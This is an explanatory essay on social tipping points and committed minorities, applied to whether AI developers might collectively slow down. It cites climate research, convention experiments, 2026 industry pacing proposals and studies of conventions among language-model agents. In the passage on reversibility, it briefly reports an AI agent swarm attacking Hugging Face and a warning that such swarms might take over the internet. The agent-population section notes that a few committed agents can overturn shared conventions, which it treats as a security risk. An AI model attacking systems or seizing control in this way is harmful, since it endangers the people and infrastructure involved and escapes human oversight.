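# Positive social tipping points and rapid collective restraint on AI

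## What a social tipping point is, and what it would mean for AI

A social tipping point is a threshold in a society's behaviour, technology or politics beyond which change reinforces itself until the society settles into a different stable state. The change continues even if the people who started it stop pushing. Before the threshold, pressure produces only a small change, which then reverses. Tavoni and Pizziol's examples in *Social Tipping Points* include the decline of smoking, the end of foot binding and the growth of American support for same-sex marriage. They trace the idea to nineteenth-century mathematics and chemistry, and warn that researchers still mean different things by a "social" tipping point.

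Two kinds of feedback explain why a threshold exists. In a reinforcing feedback, a change causes more of the same change. For example, a full restaurant attracts passers-by, who make it fuller. A balancing feedback pushes a system back toward its present state. For example, an employee who starts leaving the office at four instead of five hears remarks about it and goes back to leaving at five. *Positive tipping points* (Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues, 2025), part of the Global Tipping Points Report, places the tipping point where the reinforcing feedbacks overcome the balancing ones.

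The usual picture of a tipping point is a ball in a valley, separated by a hill from a second valley. The slopes represent balancing feedbacks, which roll the ball back after a push. The deeper the valley, the harder the push it can absorb. Once the ball passes the top of the hill, it rolls down into the second valley, where new balancing feedbacks hold it. A hard push can get the ball over the hill, and a small one is enough if the hill is worn down first. Opponents of the change can also make the first valley deeper, which is how Tavoni and Pizziol describe lobbying and misinformation by fossil-fuel interests.

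Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, put the same thought into a formula. The loop gain, g, measures how much change one round of change produces in the next:

Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

Suppose 100 people take up a habit, and each round of newcomers recruits 80% as many people as it contains (g = 0.8). The rounds shrink from 100 to 80, 64, 51 and so on, and the habit stops spreading after reaching 500 people in total. With g = 1.1, the rounds grow from 100 to 110, 121 and so on, until people run out or some new resistance appears. So a campaign can reach five times as many people as it started with and still not pass a tipping point.

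Speed is a poor guide to whether a change counts as tipping. Abrams and colleagues require three properties: self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence, meaning that the system does not drift back by itself once the original pressure eases. Smartphones spread very fast and locked their users in, but on this account their spread was fast growth rather than tipping, because it never showed a sharp threshold. Gradual global warming does not qualify either, because it is a one-directional trend that follows its cause, with no feedback loop of its own that takes over. The collapse of an ice sheet can qualify even though it takes millennia.

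In societies, the threshold is the hardest of the three properties to determine. It depends on several conditions at once (price, law, habit, what the neighbours do), so no single percentage defines it. People can also anticipate a threshold and act to move it.

### Conventions, norms and chains of followers

Many of the things that tip in a society are conventions or social norms. A convention is a behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and benefit from doing the same. Standing on one side of an escalator is a convention, because hardly anyone minds which side it is as long as everyone uses the same one. A social norm is a behaviour that people follow because others do it and expect it of them, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Waiting in a queue is a norm, because people at the back would be served sooner if they pushed in.

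The difference matters for AI. Once everybody has changed sides on the escalator, nobody has a reason to change back. A norm lasts only if people keep following it despite a constant temptation to break it, and an AI company that slows down along with its rivals may still profit from speeding up.

Critical mass is the smallest share of a population that must adopt or commit to a new behaviour for the rest to follow. If three people stand to applaud in a concert hall, they usually stand alone, but if the front rows stand, those behind can no longer see the stage and the whole hall gets up. Alkemade and colleagues report that estimates of the critical mass from models and studies range from 10 to 43 percent of a population, most commonly around 25 percent.

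People also differ in how many others must act before they will, a number called their individual threshold. A cascade is a chain in which each actor's change brings the next actor to its threshold. Suppose a dinner has gone on too long, and a guest with an early train gets up to leave. A couple who didn't want to be first then leave too, and after those three departures everyone else follows. If the guest with the train hadn't come, the others might have stayed until one in the morning, even though they were just as tired.

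Hysteresis means that undoing a change takes more than reversing what caused it. For example, a group of friends moves its chat to a new app because the old one is down for a day. The next morning the old app works again, but nobody goes back. Abrams and colleagues explain that once fertilizer has turned a clear lake murky, people usually have to cut the inflow far below the level at which the water turned murky to make it clear again.

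### How climate researchers came to look for "positive" tipping points

Climate scientists first used the term "tipping point" for dangers such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet or the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. The hopeful use grew out of the need to cut carbon emissions far faster than ordinary policy had done. *Activating social tipping dynamics for a global decarbonization by 2050* (Otto, 2021) starts from the fact that emissions were still rising by up to 2 percent a year until 2019, while limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require them to fall by 7 percent a year or more.

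In *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth's climate by 2050* (2020), Ilona Otto and her co-authors asked where a limited push might set off a much larger change. They drew on an expert survey, a workshop and a literature review to propose interventions, including ending fossil-fuel subsidies, building carbon-neutral cities, selling off fossil-fuel assets and highlighting the moral implications of burning fossil fuels. Alkemade and colleagues have since estimated that decarbonization must go more than five times faster than current trends for a reasonable chance of keeping warming well below 2 °C, and they conclude that this requires positive tipping points.

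That conclusion deserves some suspicion, because the world's need for a self-propelling change is not evidence that one is available. Tavoni and Pizziol doubt that anyone can reliably predict when a society has reached a threshold, let alone design an intervention that would push it across. They also call the cost-effectiveness of such interventions an open question.

People who promote the idea acknowledge that tipping takes work. Smith, Zimm and Lenton (2023), in *‘Tipping points’ can be positive too*, compare it to a bored boy rocking his chair onto its back legs. A poke of the toe is enough to tip the chair when it is near the balance point, but getting it there takes real effort. Their main example is Norway, where campaigning for electric cars began in the late 1980s but the market took off only from 2011.

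"Positive" describes the outcome, not the mechanism. Alkemade and colleagues acknowledge that calling an outcome positive is a value judgement, and they base theirs on the goal of a sustainable and just future. The same self-reinforcing imitation that spreads solar panels also spreads false beliefs about vaccines. Tavoni and Pizziol add that researchers cannot yet predict which way a society will go when committed minorities push in opposite directions.

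*Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) makes a sharper criticism, that work on positive tipping points often ignores who decides what counts as positive, and for whom. More electric cars may leave the rest of an unjust system unchanged. Alkemade and colleagues concede part of this when they say that replacing petrol cars is good but driving less would be better. A society can tip into a second-best state, and the new balancing feedbacks will then hold it there.

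### A shift toward restraint

Applied to AI, the idea is that a move toward restraint might continue on its own once started. Restraint here means slowing, limiting, placing conditions on or halting the development of more powerful AI. The first valley is the present race between frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Commercial pressures keep them in it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the main pressure, which is that a company that delays training or release can lose ground to rivals that do not.

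For AI development to tip toward restraint, one actor's restraint would have to make restraint easier or more attractive for the next. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believes that such a feedback loop already exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls it a "Race to the Top" and gives an example from hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice.

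This is a reinforcing feedback in the strict sense, though the evidence for it is the testimony of an interested party. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but points out that candidates who want the job may praise the practice to fit in, which would give rival firms a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. The example also doesn't establish how large the gain is, since companies may readily copy a cheap practice but hardly ever an expensive one.

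Four groups would have to move.

- **The public**, as voters and customers. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* quotes, holds that business loses power over an issue as the issue gains political weight.
- **The staff of frontier developers**, who can object, resign or refuse an offer. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that several chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026 just after a leading Anthropic researcher had resigned. The order of events does not prove that the one caused the other.
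- **The companies themselves**, each of which watches what the others do.
- **Governments**, which can bind a developer that no example would persuade. They may also have to give permission, because competitors who simply agree to slow down together could face a charge of running a cartel.

Governments are rivals, so they may be the slowest group to move. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing down companies and countries could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

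Restraint can take such different forms that people who agree on the need for it may disagree about what it should involve. The mildest forms are disclosure requirements. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Outside audits go further, as do embedded evaluators, who are independent experts working inside a company with the same access as an employee. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) models these evaluators on bank supervisors who sit among a bank's own staff.

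Other proposals would allow progress only if a test is passed. In August, Siegler (2026) pointed to two examples in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. One was a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and the other was a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body to test them across the industry. Amodei's legislative outline, published on 30 November 2026, would let the government block a model it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

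Amodei's outline would also require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

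The most extreme form of restraint is a halt. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month, would go further by outlawing AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pausing advanced development until federal rules exist.

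Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, fear that Amodei's scheme would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, an industry could tip quickly into audits and stay in that second-best state, with the audits serving as a reason to go no further.

Some people reject restraint as harmful or needless, most often because they think that whoever holds back lets someone worse build powerful AI first. Amodei himself uses this argument against a halt, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, does not accept that the industry even needs to slow down. China has called the American talk of pacing a "Cold War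 tactic".

A cascade would weaken only one of the two parts of Amodei's case, the fear of rivals. That fear works like an individual threshold because it shrinks with every rival that joins, so a government or company that refuses to move before the others might do so once enough of them have. The loss of benefits stays the same, since a cure delayed by five years is just as late however many countries agreed to wait. Anyone who objects mainly on that ground will not change their mind because others do.

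Whether such a shift could come in time depends on how hard the present course becomes to reverse. Abrams and colleagues do not discuss AI, but they distinguish changes that nobody can undo, such as the loss of an ice sheet, from changes that people could undo only at great economic or social cost. Dependence on fossil fuels is the second kind, because of sunk investment, supply chains, habits and institutions, and reliance on AI could come to resemble it. For example, a firm that has stopped training junior programmers cannot get them back just by giving up its AI tools. Each adjustment of this sort makes the present course harder to leave, so a push that would have been enough one year may be too weak a few years later. The models' growing abilities also limit the time available. Norway's electric-car campaigners needed more than twenty years, but Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within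 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that had attacked the software platform Hugging Face that summer might be able to take over the entire internet. He added that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

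## How a committed minority overturns a convention

One person can start a change in a group's behavior, but only if someone else is ready to go second. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much the outcome can depend on that second person. His example is a crowd that might riot. Each member has a threshold for joining in, which is low for people who would gain a lot from a riot or have little to fear from an arrest. Granovetter calls people with a threshold of zero "instigators", because they riot even when nobody else does.

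In a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would break a window and nobody would join, because everyone else would be waiting to see at least two rioters.

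The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, and an opinion poll could hardly detect the difference. Yet someone who saw only the outcomes would take the first crowd for a mob and the second for peaceful citizens with one troublemaker. A sudden mass change or a failed protest is therefore weak evidence of how badly people wanted change.

A committed minority can tip the second crowd into a full riot. If one more person joins who will riot whatever the others do, two people are rioting, which is enough for the two with threshold 2. That makes four, which brings in the people with thresholds 3 and 4, and the chain continues until everyone is rioting. If the lowest threshold after the instigator's had been 10, the extra person would have drawn in no one else, and the crowd would have needed ten committed rioters, including the instigator.

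Such a "crowd" could also consist of AI companies that wait for their rivals to slow down. The model doesn't explain why anyone has the threshold they have, but looking at what a single person gains and loses by switching helps to explain it.

### What it takes for one person to switch

Suppose office workers work in pairs that change every day, and each person uses either an old program or a new one. Work goes smoothly when both partners use the same program. Let *a* be the benefit of matching on the old program and *b* the benefit of matching on the new one. The old program also brings a private gain, *t*, whoever the partner is, for example because a long-time user knows its keyboard shortcuts.

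If a share *p* of the others already use the new program, then on an average day

- staying with the old program pays (1 − p)a + t
- switching to the new program pays pb

Switching is better when pb is larger than (1 − p)a + t. Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives the switching point:

p* = (a + t) / (a + b)

A person gains by switching once the share of others on the new program exceeds p*. If the two programs are equally good (a = b = 1) and there is no private gain, p* is 0.5. A private gain of 0.5 raises p* to 0.75. Once the private gain reaches 1, p* is 1, and the person has no reason to switch even if everyone else has. A better new program lowers p*. With b = 3, a = 1 and no private gain, p* is 0.25.

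This expresses the difference between a convention and a costly social norm in numbers. For an AI company, *t* would be the profit it keeps from speed regardless of what its rivals do, and *b* would be the gain from matching their restraint. If *t* is at least as large as *b*, the company won't adopt restraint, however many rivals do. Somebody would first have to change the payoffs, for instance with a law that fines developers for skipping a safety test.

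The formula seems to leave little room for minorities. Even in the easiest case, where two behaviours are equally good, half the population must change before anybody has a reason to. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Damon Centola, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes this as the classic economic view, in which overturning an established equilibrium takes 51 percent of the population. He ran an experiment to test it.

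### Ten groups naming a face

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round the software paired the players at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. They then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to a new partner.

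The players didn't know whom they were playing with or how many people were in the group, and nobody offered them money for group-wide agreement. Every group still settled on a single name, because each player was trying to match the next partner.

At that point the committed minority began to enter a different name, such as "Mary", in every round, whatever their partners did. These players were confederates of the researchers and made up between 15 and 35 percent of a group. The other players couldn't tell them from ordinary participants. Neither name was worth more than the other, so this was the case with no private gain, where p* is 50 percent.

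Centola and colleagues arranged the groups in five pairs. In each pair, one group had a committed minority of less than 25 percent and the other had one of 25 percent or more.

- Below 25 percent, a few players tried the new name and then went back to the old one. By the final round, an average of only 6 percent of the uncommitted players were using it.
- With 25 to 27 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the uncommitted players had adopted the new name by the end.
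- With 31 percent, the whole group had adopted it.

In one pair of groups, a single additional committed person made the difference. Centola described such a case to Scientific American, involving two groups of 20 members each. Four committed members failed to change the convention in the first group, while five converted everyone in the second.

The researchers predicted a threshold of about a quarter before they ran the trials. They used data from earlier games on the same website to estimate how many past rounds players keep in mind, then put that number into a model. Because the prediction came first, its match with the results is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards would be.

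Ten groups is still a small sample. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. No group had a minority between those sizes, so the data don't support the magazine's report that the established name held all the way up to 24 percent.

The setting was also very favourable to change. Nobody is attached to a name for a stranger's face, and the players risked only a few ten-cent losses while the names were in conflict. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment to an established behaviour would add resistance. A harder test comes from experiments in which the old norm pays some of the players. The confederates also had an advantage over real campaigners because they couldn't get discouraged.

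### Why 25 percent can be enough when the switching point is 50

A player who knew that a quarter of the group said "Mary" would stick to the old name, which would match three times out of four. But the players know only their own recent encounters, and some of those samples are unrepresentative.

In the model that Centola and colleagues use, each player remembers the last 12 encounters and picks the name that occurred most often in them. This rule correctly predicted about 80 percent of the real players' choices. If a quarter of all players use the new name, the average player has met it three times in the last 12 encounters. A few have met it seven times by chance, and they switch. While they use the new name, everyone else meets it a little more often than they would from the committed members alone. As a result, a few more players meet it often enough to switch, and the process repeats.

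A short calculation shows when this process feeds on itself. It is a simplification of the model. Let C be the committed share of the group, p the share of all players who currently use the new name, and X the number of times a player has met it in 12 encounters. X then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 12 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Uncommitted players use the new name if X is above 6, and choose at random if it is exactly 6:

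p(next) = C + (1 − C) × [P(X > 6) + ½ P(X = 6)]

At the start only the committed members use the new name, so p = C. Feeding each result back into the formula gives these shares:

| Step | 20% committed | 25% committed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 20.9% | 27.6% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 21.2% | 30.1% |
| 6 | 21.3% | 32.4% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 36.0% |
| 13 | 21.3% | 42.8% |
| 15 | 21.3% | 59.1% |
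| 17 | 21.3% | 99.1% |

When 20 percent of players are committed, only about 1.2 percent of the others get a run that makes them switch in the first step. They are too few to draw in many more, so the share using the new convention stalls just above 21 percent, where as many players switch back as switch to it.

With 25 percent of the population committed, the first step converts 3.4 percent of the others. Growth then slows, and when the new convention's share reaches about 32 percent, it is rising by less than one percentage point per step. Growth never stops, however, and it speeds up after that, with more than half of the population switching between steps 13 and 17.

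The reason is the loop gain described in the previous section. At the point where the first group stalls, each additional user of the new name brings in only about 0.3 more users. In the second group, the loop gain passes 1 at about 32 percent, and beyond that point each additional user brings in more than one other.

Testing values of C between 20 and 25 percent gives a threshold of 24.2 percent, close to the 24.3 percent that Centola and colleagues report for large populations. This match does not independently confirm their figure, because the calculation uses their decision rule and memory length. The calculation also replaces all 12 memories at each step, whereas a real player replaces one per encounter, so the steps in the table are not rounds of the game. And it ignores chance, which in a group of 24 people can let a smaller minority succeed or make a larger one fail. For games as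 short as the real ones, the researchers' own model puts the threshold anywhere between 20 and 30 percent.

The calculation also shows that a campaign can learn little from its early results. With 24 percent committed, the share of all players using the new name stalls at about 30 percent, and only 7 or 8 percent of the uncommitted players use it at any time. One more percentage point of committed members would eventually convert everybody. Centola told Scientific American that just below the threshold "you don't see very much effect", and that people in faltering movements tend to give up without knowing how close they were. But a movement with few converts may also be nowhere near a threshold, and the two situations look alike to its members.

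The minority wins because other people rely on unrepresentative samples of what others do, so its task gets harder when those samples improve. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, a minority of little more than 10 percent can tip players who remember only their last four encounters, but it takes about 40 percent to tip players who remember 100. Accurate public figures on what everyone is doing should have the same effect as a long memory, and so protect a convention that most people still follow. The threshold did not vary with population size between 1,000 and 100,000 people, and it fell only slightly, to somewhat above 20 percent, when each player could meet just a few others.

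The size of the minority needed depends heavily on the payoffs. In the simulations, fewer than 10 percent committed are enough when the new name pays twice as much as the old one. A minority can still win when the old name pays twice as much, which makes p* two thirds. The researchers write that players who are biased toward the established behaviour require "only marginally larger" minorities. That may be right for a slight bias. But the simplified calculation above, which also gives just under 10 percent for the favourable case, gives about 43 percent for the unfavourable one, a share that few campaigns ever assemble.

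### Other estimates, and what they count

The best-known lower figure, 10 percent, comes from *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011), which models people with a much shorter memory. A person in this model can hold two opinions at once. Someone who believes only B and hears A adds A, then drops B if the next thing they hear is A again. Two hearings in a row can therefore convert a person, whereas in the model of Centola and colleagues the new name has to outnumber the old one in 12 encounters. According to Centola and colleagues, the two models differ only in this decision rule, and that difference moves the threshold from about 10 percent to 24 percent.

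Xie and colleagues also worked out how long the change takes. Above the threshold, the time grows with the logarithm of the population, so a far larger society needs only somewhat longer. Below it, the minority will eventually win by chance in any finite population, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of people, so in a country of millions the change would effectively never happen.

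They consider their model suitable for opinions that people lose little by changing, or change without thinking. It doesn't include payoffs, so it is a doubtful guide to choices in which people have something to lose. The players in the naming game, who had ten cents at stake each time, didn't behave as the model predicts.

Small changes to such models also change the threshold, the share of committed people needed to overturn a convention. It falls to about 7 percent if only the listener in a conversation revises their opinion, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) puts it between 10 and 40 percent when some people are more committed than others. In the models that *Network resilience* (2020) reviews, a smaller group is enough when its members are more committed.

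The most extreme case is in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), which models people who talk in groups and often fail to adopt what their group has agreed on. In one simulation, a single committed person in a population of 327 (0.3 percent) overturned the convention. This result shows what a model can produce under the right settings and is not a sound basis for planning a campaign.

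Estimates from outside the laboratory vary just as much. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a range of 3.5 to 40 percent across the literature. Researchers studying women in corporate leadership have suggested that conventions about gender start to shift when women hold about 30 percent of the posts, or even close to 40. Those figures count all the women in these posts, whether or not they are pushing for change.

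The range of 10 to 43 percent that Alkemade and colleagues quote comes from a review, *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025). It draws on 86 results from 13 papers. In 59 of those results, a behaviour that began with a minority spread to a majority. The average tipping point was 24 percent in models and 27 or 28 percent in experiments and observations.

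The average threshold of about 25 percent is less certain than it looks. Of the real-world and laboratory cases that tipped, only 36 percent had done so by the time adoption reached a quarter of the population, compared with 56 percent of the modelled cases. Everall and colleagues note that several models produce very low thresholds that no empirical study has reproduced, and they suspect those models are too optimistic. Some systems they reviewed never tipped, although adoption briefly accelerated at a quarter or less.

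Their "tipping point" also includes converts. It is the share of the population that has adopted the change when adoption is accelerating fastest, whereas the naming game's figure counts only the committed minority. In the calculation above, with 25 percent committed, adoption accelerates fastest only after more than half of the players have adopted the new name. The two measures would therefore give 25 percent and more than 50 percent for the same run, so the range of 10 to 43 percent should not be read as the number of activists a movement needs.

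Centola and colleagues warn that they do not expect 25 percent to be "a universal value" for changing conventions. In their model, the threshold changes with how much players remember and with the payoffs. Nor does a poll in which 25 percent of voters favour a pause in AI development show that a critical mass exists. The committed players acted on the new convention in every round, at their partners' expense, and they met everyone else in the group. Most people who tell a pollster that AI should slow down never act on that view at someone else's expense.

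Employees come closer to it. Centola considers businesses a good setting for this mechanism, since people at work spend most of the day trying to coordinate with colleagues and want to be seen as good members of the firm. If a quarter of the engineers at an AI developer refused to review a colleague's experiment without a written risk assessment, the others might well start writing them, because experiments without one would keep getting held up at review. That would change a working convention, but the mechanism applies less clearly to the decision to train the company's next model, because profit depends on that decision and the people who make it are not paired at random with junior engineers.

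Scientific American lists three things that can defeat a large enough minority even in suitable settings: too little contact with the rest of the population, a rival committed minority, and active resistance. Centola believes the threshold stays well below 50 percent despite them. The experiment included none of the three, so it cannot show whether he is right.

### Thresholds in populations of AI agents

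Researchers can test whether the threshold depends on how people decide by repeating the experiment with a different kind of decision-maker. They can now use AI agents, which are copies of a language model that act on their own within a set task. Each model has its own decision rule, so researchers can run the same game with one model after another.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied conventions among agents run on four language models. Baronchelli had also worked on the earlier experiment with human players. Most of the populations had 24 agents. In each encounter, two agents each chose a letter of the alphabet, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions listed its last few encounters, usually five, but didn't mention a wider population. Shared conventions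 still emerged, within about 15 rounds in three of the four models. The researchers then introduced agents that always chose a letter other than the established one.

The populations had tipping points, as the human groups did, but at very different levels. In one, a committed group of 2 percent was enough, which is a single agent in a population of 48. In another, a minority was not enough, and the committed group had to reach 67 percent. A third population abandoned its convention with no committed agents.

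The explanation lies in how the agents respond to experience. In the main test, with two letters, agents with no memory of earlier rounds chose each letter about equally often, but agents with a history did not treat the letters alike. With one model, an agent whose first two encounters were both mismatches was more likely to settle on M after one sequence of letters than on Q after the same sequence with the letters swapped. These small differences added up over repeated encounters, and the whole population came to lean toward M. A convention on the favoured letter was hard to overturn, while one on the other letter was easy. This lean works much like the private gain *t* in the formula for p*, but questioning the agents one at a time could not have revealed it.

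Later work has made the point more general. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the thresholds for many pairs of conventions in populations built from four other models. The results ranged from pairs where the population switched spontaneously, through pairs where only a committed majority could cause the switch, to pairs where no committed group of any size was enough. The same convention could be very hard to displace with one alternative and easy to displace with another. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents and found that thresholds also depend on who interacts with whom. Both teams treat this as a security problem for systems in which many AI agents work together.

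These results support the model's claim that a convention can look stable and then give way at a sharp threshold, since the pattern holds even for decision-makers that have little in common with people. They also make it very hard to believe that the critical mass is a fixed percentage, because it depends on the two competing behaviours, the population and its network.

The range of thresholds doesn't carry over to people. Ashery and colleagues state that they do not use their agents as stand-ins for people, and that the collective lean may be peculiar to language models. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations with such agents "still unreliable" because their behaviour is inconsistent and biased. But the threshold plausibly depends on the alternative in human groups too, because people also lean toward some behaviours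 and away from others. The same staff or the same public could have a low threshold for accepting outside audits of AI models and a threshold for accepting a halt that no minority could reach.

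## Why large minorities often fail

On the morning of 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, and Swedes have kept to the right ever since. Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, suspects that this story has become too compelling as a picture of social tipping. Choosing a side of the road is an unusually easy problem because drivers want only to match the people around them, they all want this equally, and they will still want it next year.

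In the naming game, a quarter of the players could overturn a group's convention. This was easy because nobody cared which name won. A slowdown in AI development would cost some companies a great deal of money, and some people think it would do harm, so even a minority much larger than a quarter can fail to bring one about.

### The price of going first

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members come to dislike their own norm. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round the software paired the players at random, and each player chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more by choosing blue, so every group settled on blue. But in every round, each player who still preferred blue had a 10 percent chance of switching to a preference for green,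 after which green paid them more. After 14 rounds, about three quarters of a group would be expected to prefer green. The players knew that preferences were changing and how fast.

When two partners chose different colours, each paid a penalty that rose with the number of people in the group who chose the other colour. A lone green player in a blue group therefore paid almost the maximum, while the blue partner paid almost nothing.

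A short calculation gives the point at which switching pays. Let *b* be the extra benefit of green to someone who prefers it, *p* the maximum penalty, and *q* the share of the group that chooses green. Suppose the penalty is *p* times the share of players on the other colour. A green player meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), which comes to p(1 − q)² on average. A blue player pays pq² on average. Green is the better choice when b is larger than the difference, p(1 − 2q), or in other words when

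q > 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

In the formula that Andreoni and colleagues use, the tipping threshold is 43 percent when the benefit is 14 percent of the maximum penalty, and it falls to 30 percent when the benefit is 40 percent of that penalty.

The researchers ran six groups under each of nine conditions.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
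| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for those who move early | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the baseline groups, the share choosing green never passed 20 percent, although by the end nearly everyone would have been better off in a green group. Andreoni and colleagues call this a conformity trap. Their model predicted that groups would almost always change if the tipping threshold was below 35 percent and almost never if it was well above, and it correctly predicted the outcome for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. But the researchers set no threshold between 30 and 43 percent, so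 the estimate of exactly where change becomes unlikely depends mostly on the model. The 35 percent also measures how entrenched a norm is, not how many supporters a campaign needs.

The drop is so sharp because somebody has to go first at a loss, and people do that only if they expect others to follow. In the model, each player estimates how many rounds sooner the change will come if they move now. With the threshold at 43 percent, going first makes sense only to players who expect it to bring the change forward by more than six rounds. At 30 percent, one and a half rounds is enough. Given the beliefs the researchers estimated from their data, about 1 percent of the players who prefer green would be hopeful enough to go first at the higher threshold, compared with about 55 percent at the lower one.

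This is a large difference from the naming game, where the committed players were confederates who ignored their losses. Here the instigators had to come from the group. They tended to like taking risks and dislike conforming. Even in groups that changed, most of them earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue.

The groups that could set their own penalties did surprisingly badly. They could have kept the penalties for deviating low, but they raised them over time. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary for general readers by Andreoni and colleagues, explains why. Players who still preferred blue started with high penalties. Players who preferred green then raised theirs too, because they wanted to avoid the many mismatches that a half-finished change would bring. Something similar could happen in an AI company. An engineer who privately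 thinks the company is moving too fast may still be annoyed with a colleague who holds up a launch, because a delay by only one team is a nuisance to all the others.

Telling everybody what everybody wanted helped most. Five of six groups switched to green after a poll, and four of six did with public information, though the costs and benefits were unchanged. (The later summary gives the total for both as ten of twelve rather than nine.) Instant feedback on what people were *doing* had no such effect and reduced the number of attempts, apparently because the first people to try green learned at once that they were alone. A public tracker of which AI companies have paused could similarly discourage attempts in its early months, when it would mainly show that none had paused.

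Rewarding the pioneers was not enough either. The researchers offered a bonus to the four players who had chosen the winning colour for longest. A band of instigators formed in all six groups, but only three groups tipped. The bonus did nothing for people slightly less willing to switch, and a cascade needs them as much as it needs the pioneers. Similarly, praise and good publicity for the first AI company to slow down would leave the second and third with as much to lose by slowing down as before.

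Once a group in the experiment had switched to green, hardly anyone was tempted to go back. In that respect, the experiment favored change more than the AI industry does.

### Whom a campaign persuades first

Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, argue that beginning with the people who are easiest to persuade, as most campaigns do, is probably the worst way to start a cascade. Their study consists of mathematical models and simulations, and their main example is the cutting of girls' genitals, which many families practise partly so that their daughters can marry.

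The reasoning is easiest to see with ten people. Suppose the number of others who must act before each of them will act is

1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9

At the start, nobody acts. A campaign has enough money to win over three people, who will then act whatever the others do. If it picks the three people with the lowest thresholds (1, 2 and 3), nobody else joins, because the next person won't act until five others have. If it picks the three with the highest thresholds (8, 9 and 9), the three with the lowest join them. With six people acting, those with thresholds of 5, 6 and 6 join, followed by the person with a threshold of 7, so all ten act. Picking three people at random, say those with thresholds of 2, 6 and 9, also leads all ten to act.

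People who are easy to persuade would have changed anyway, so a campaign that focuses on them leaves only people who are hard to persuade for social influence to change. Efferson and colleagues prove that, in their model, targeting people at random always produces at least as much further change as targeting those who are easy to persuade, and targeting resistant people produces at least as much as targeting at random.

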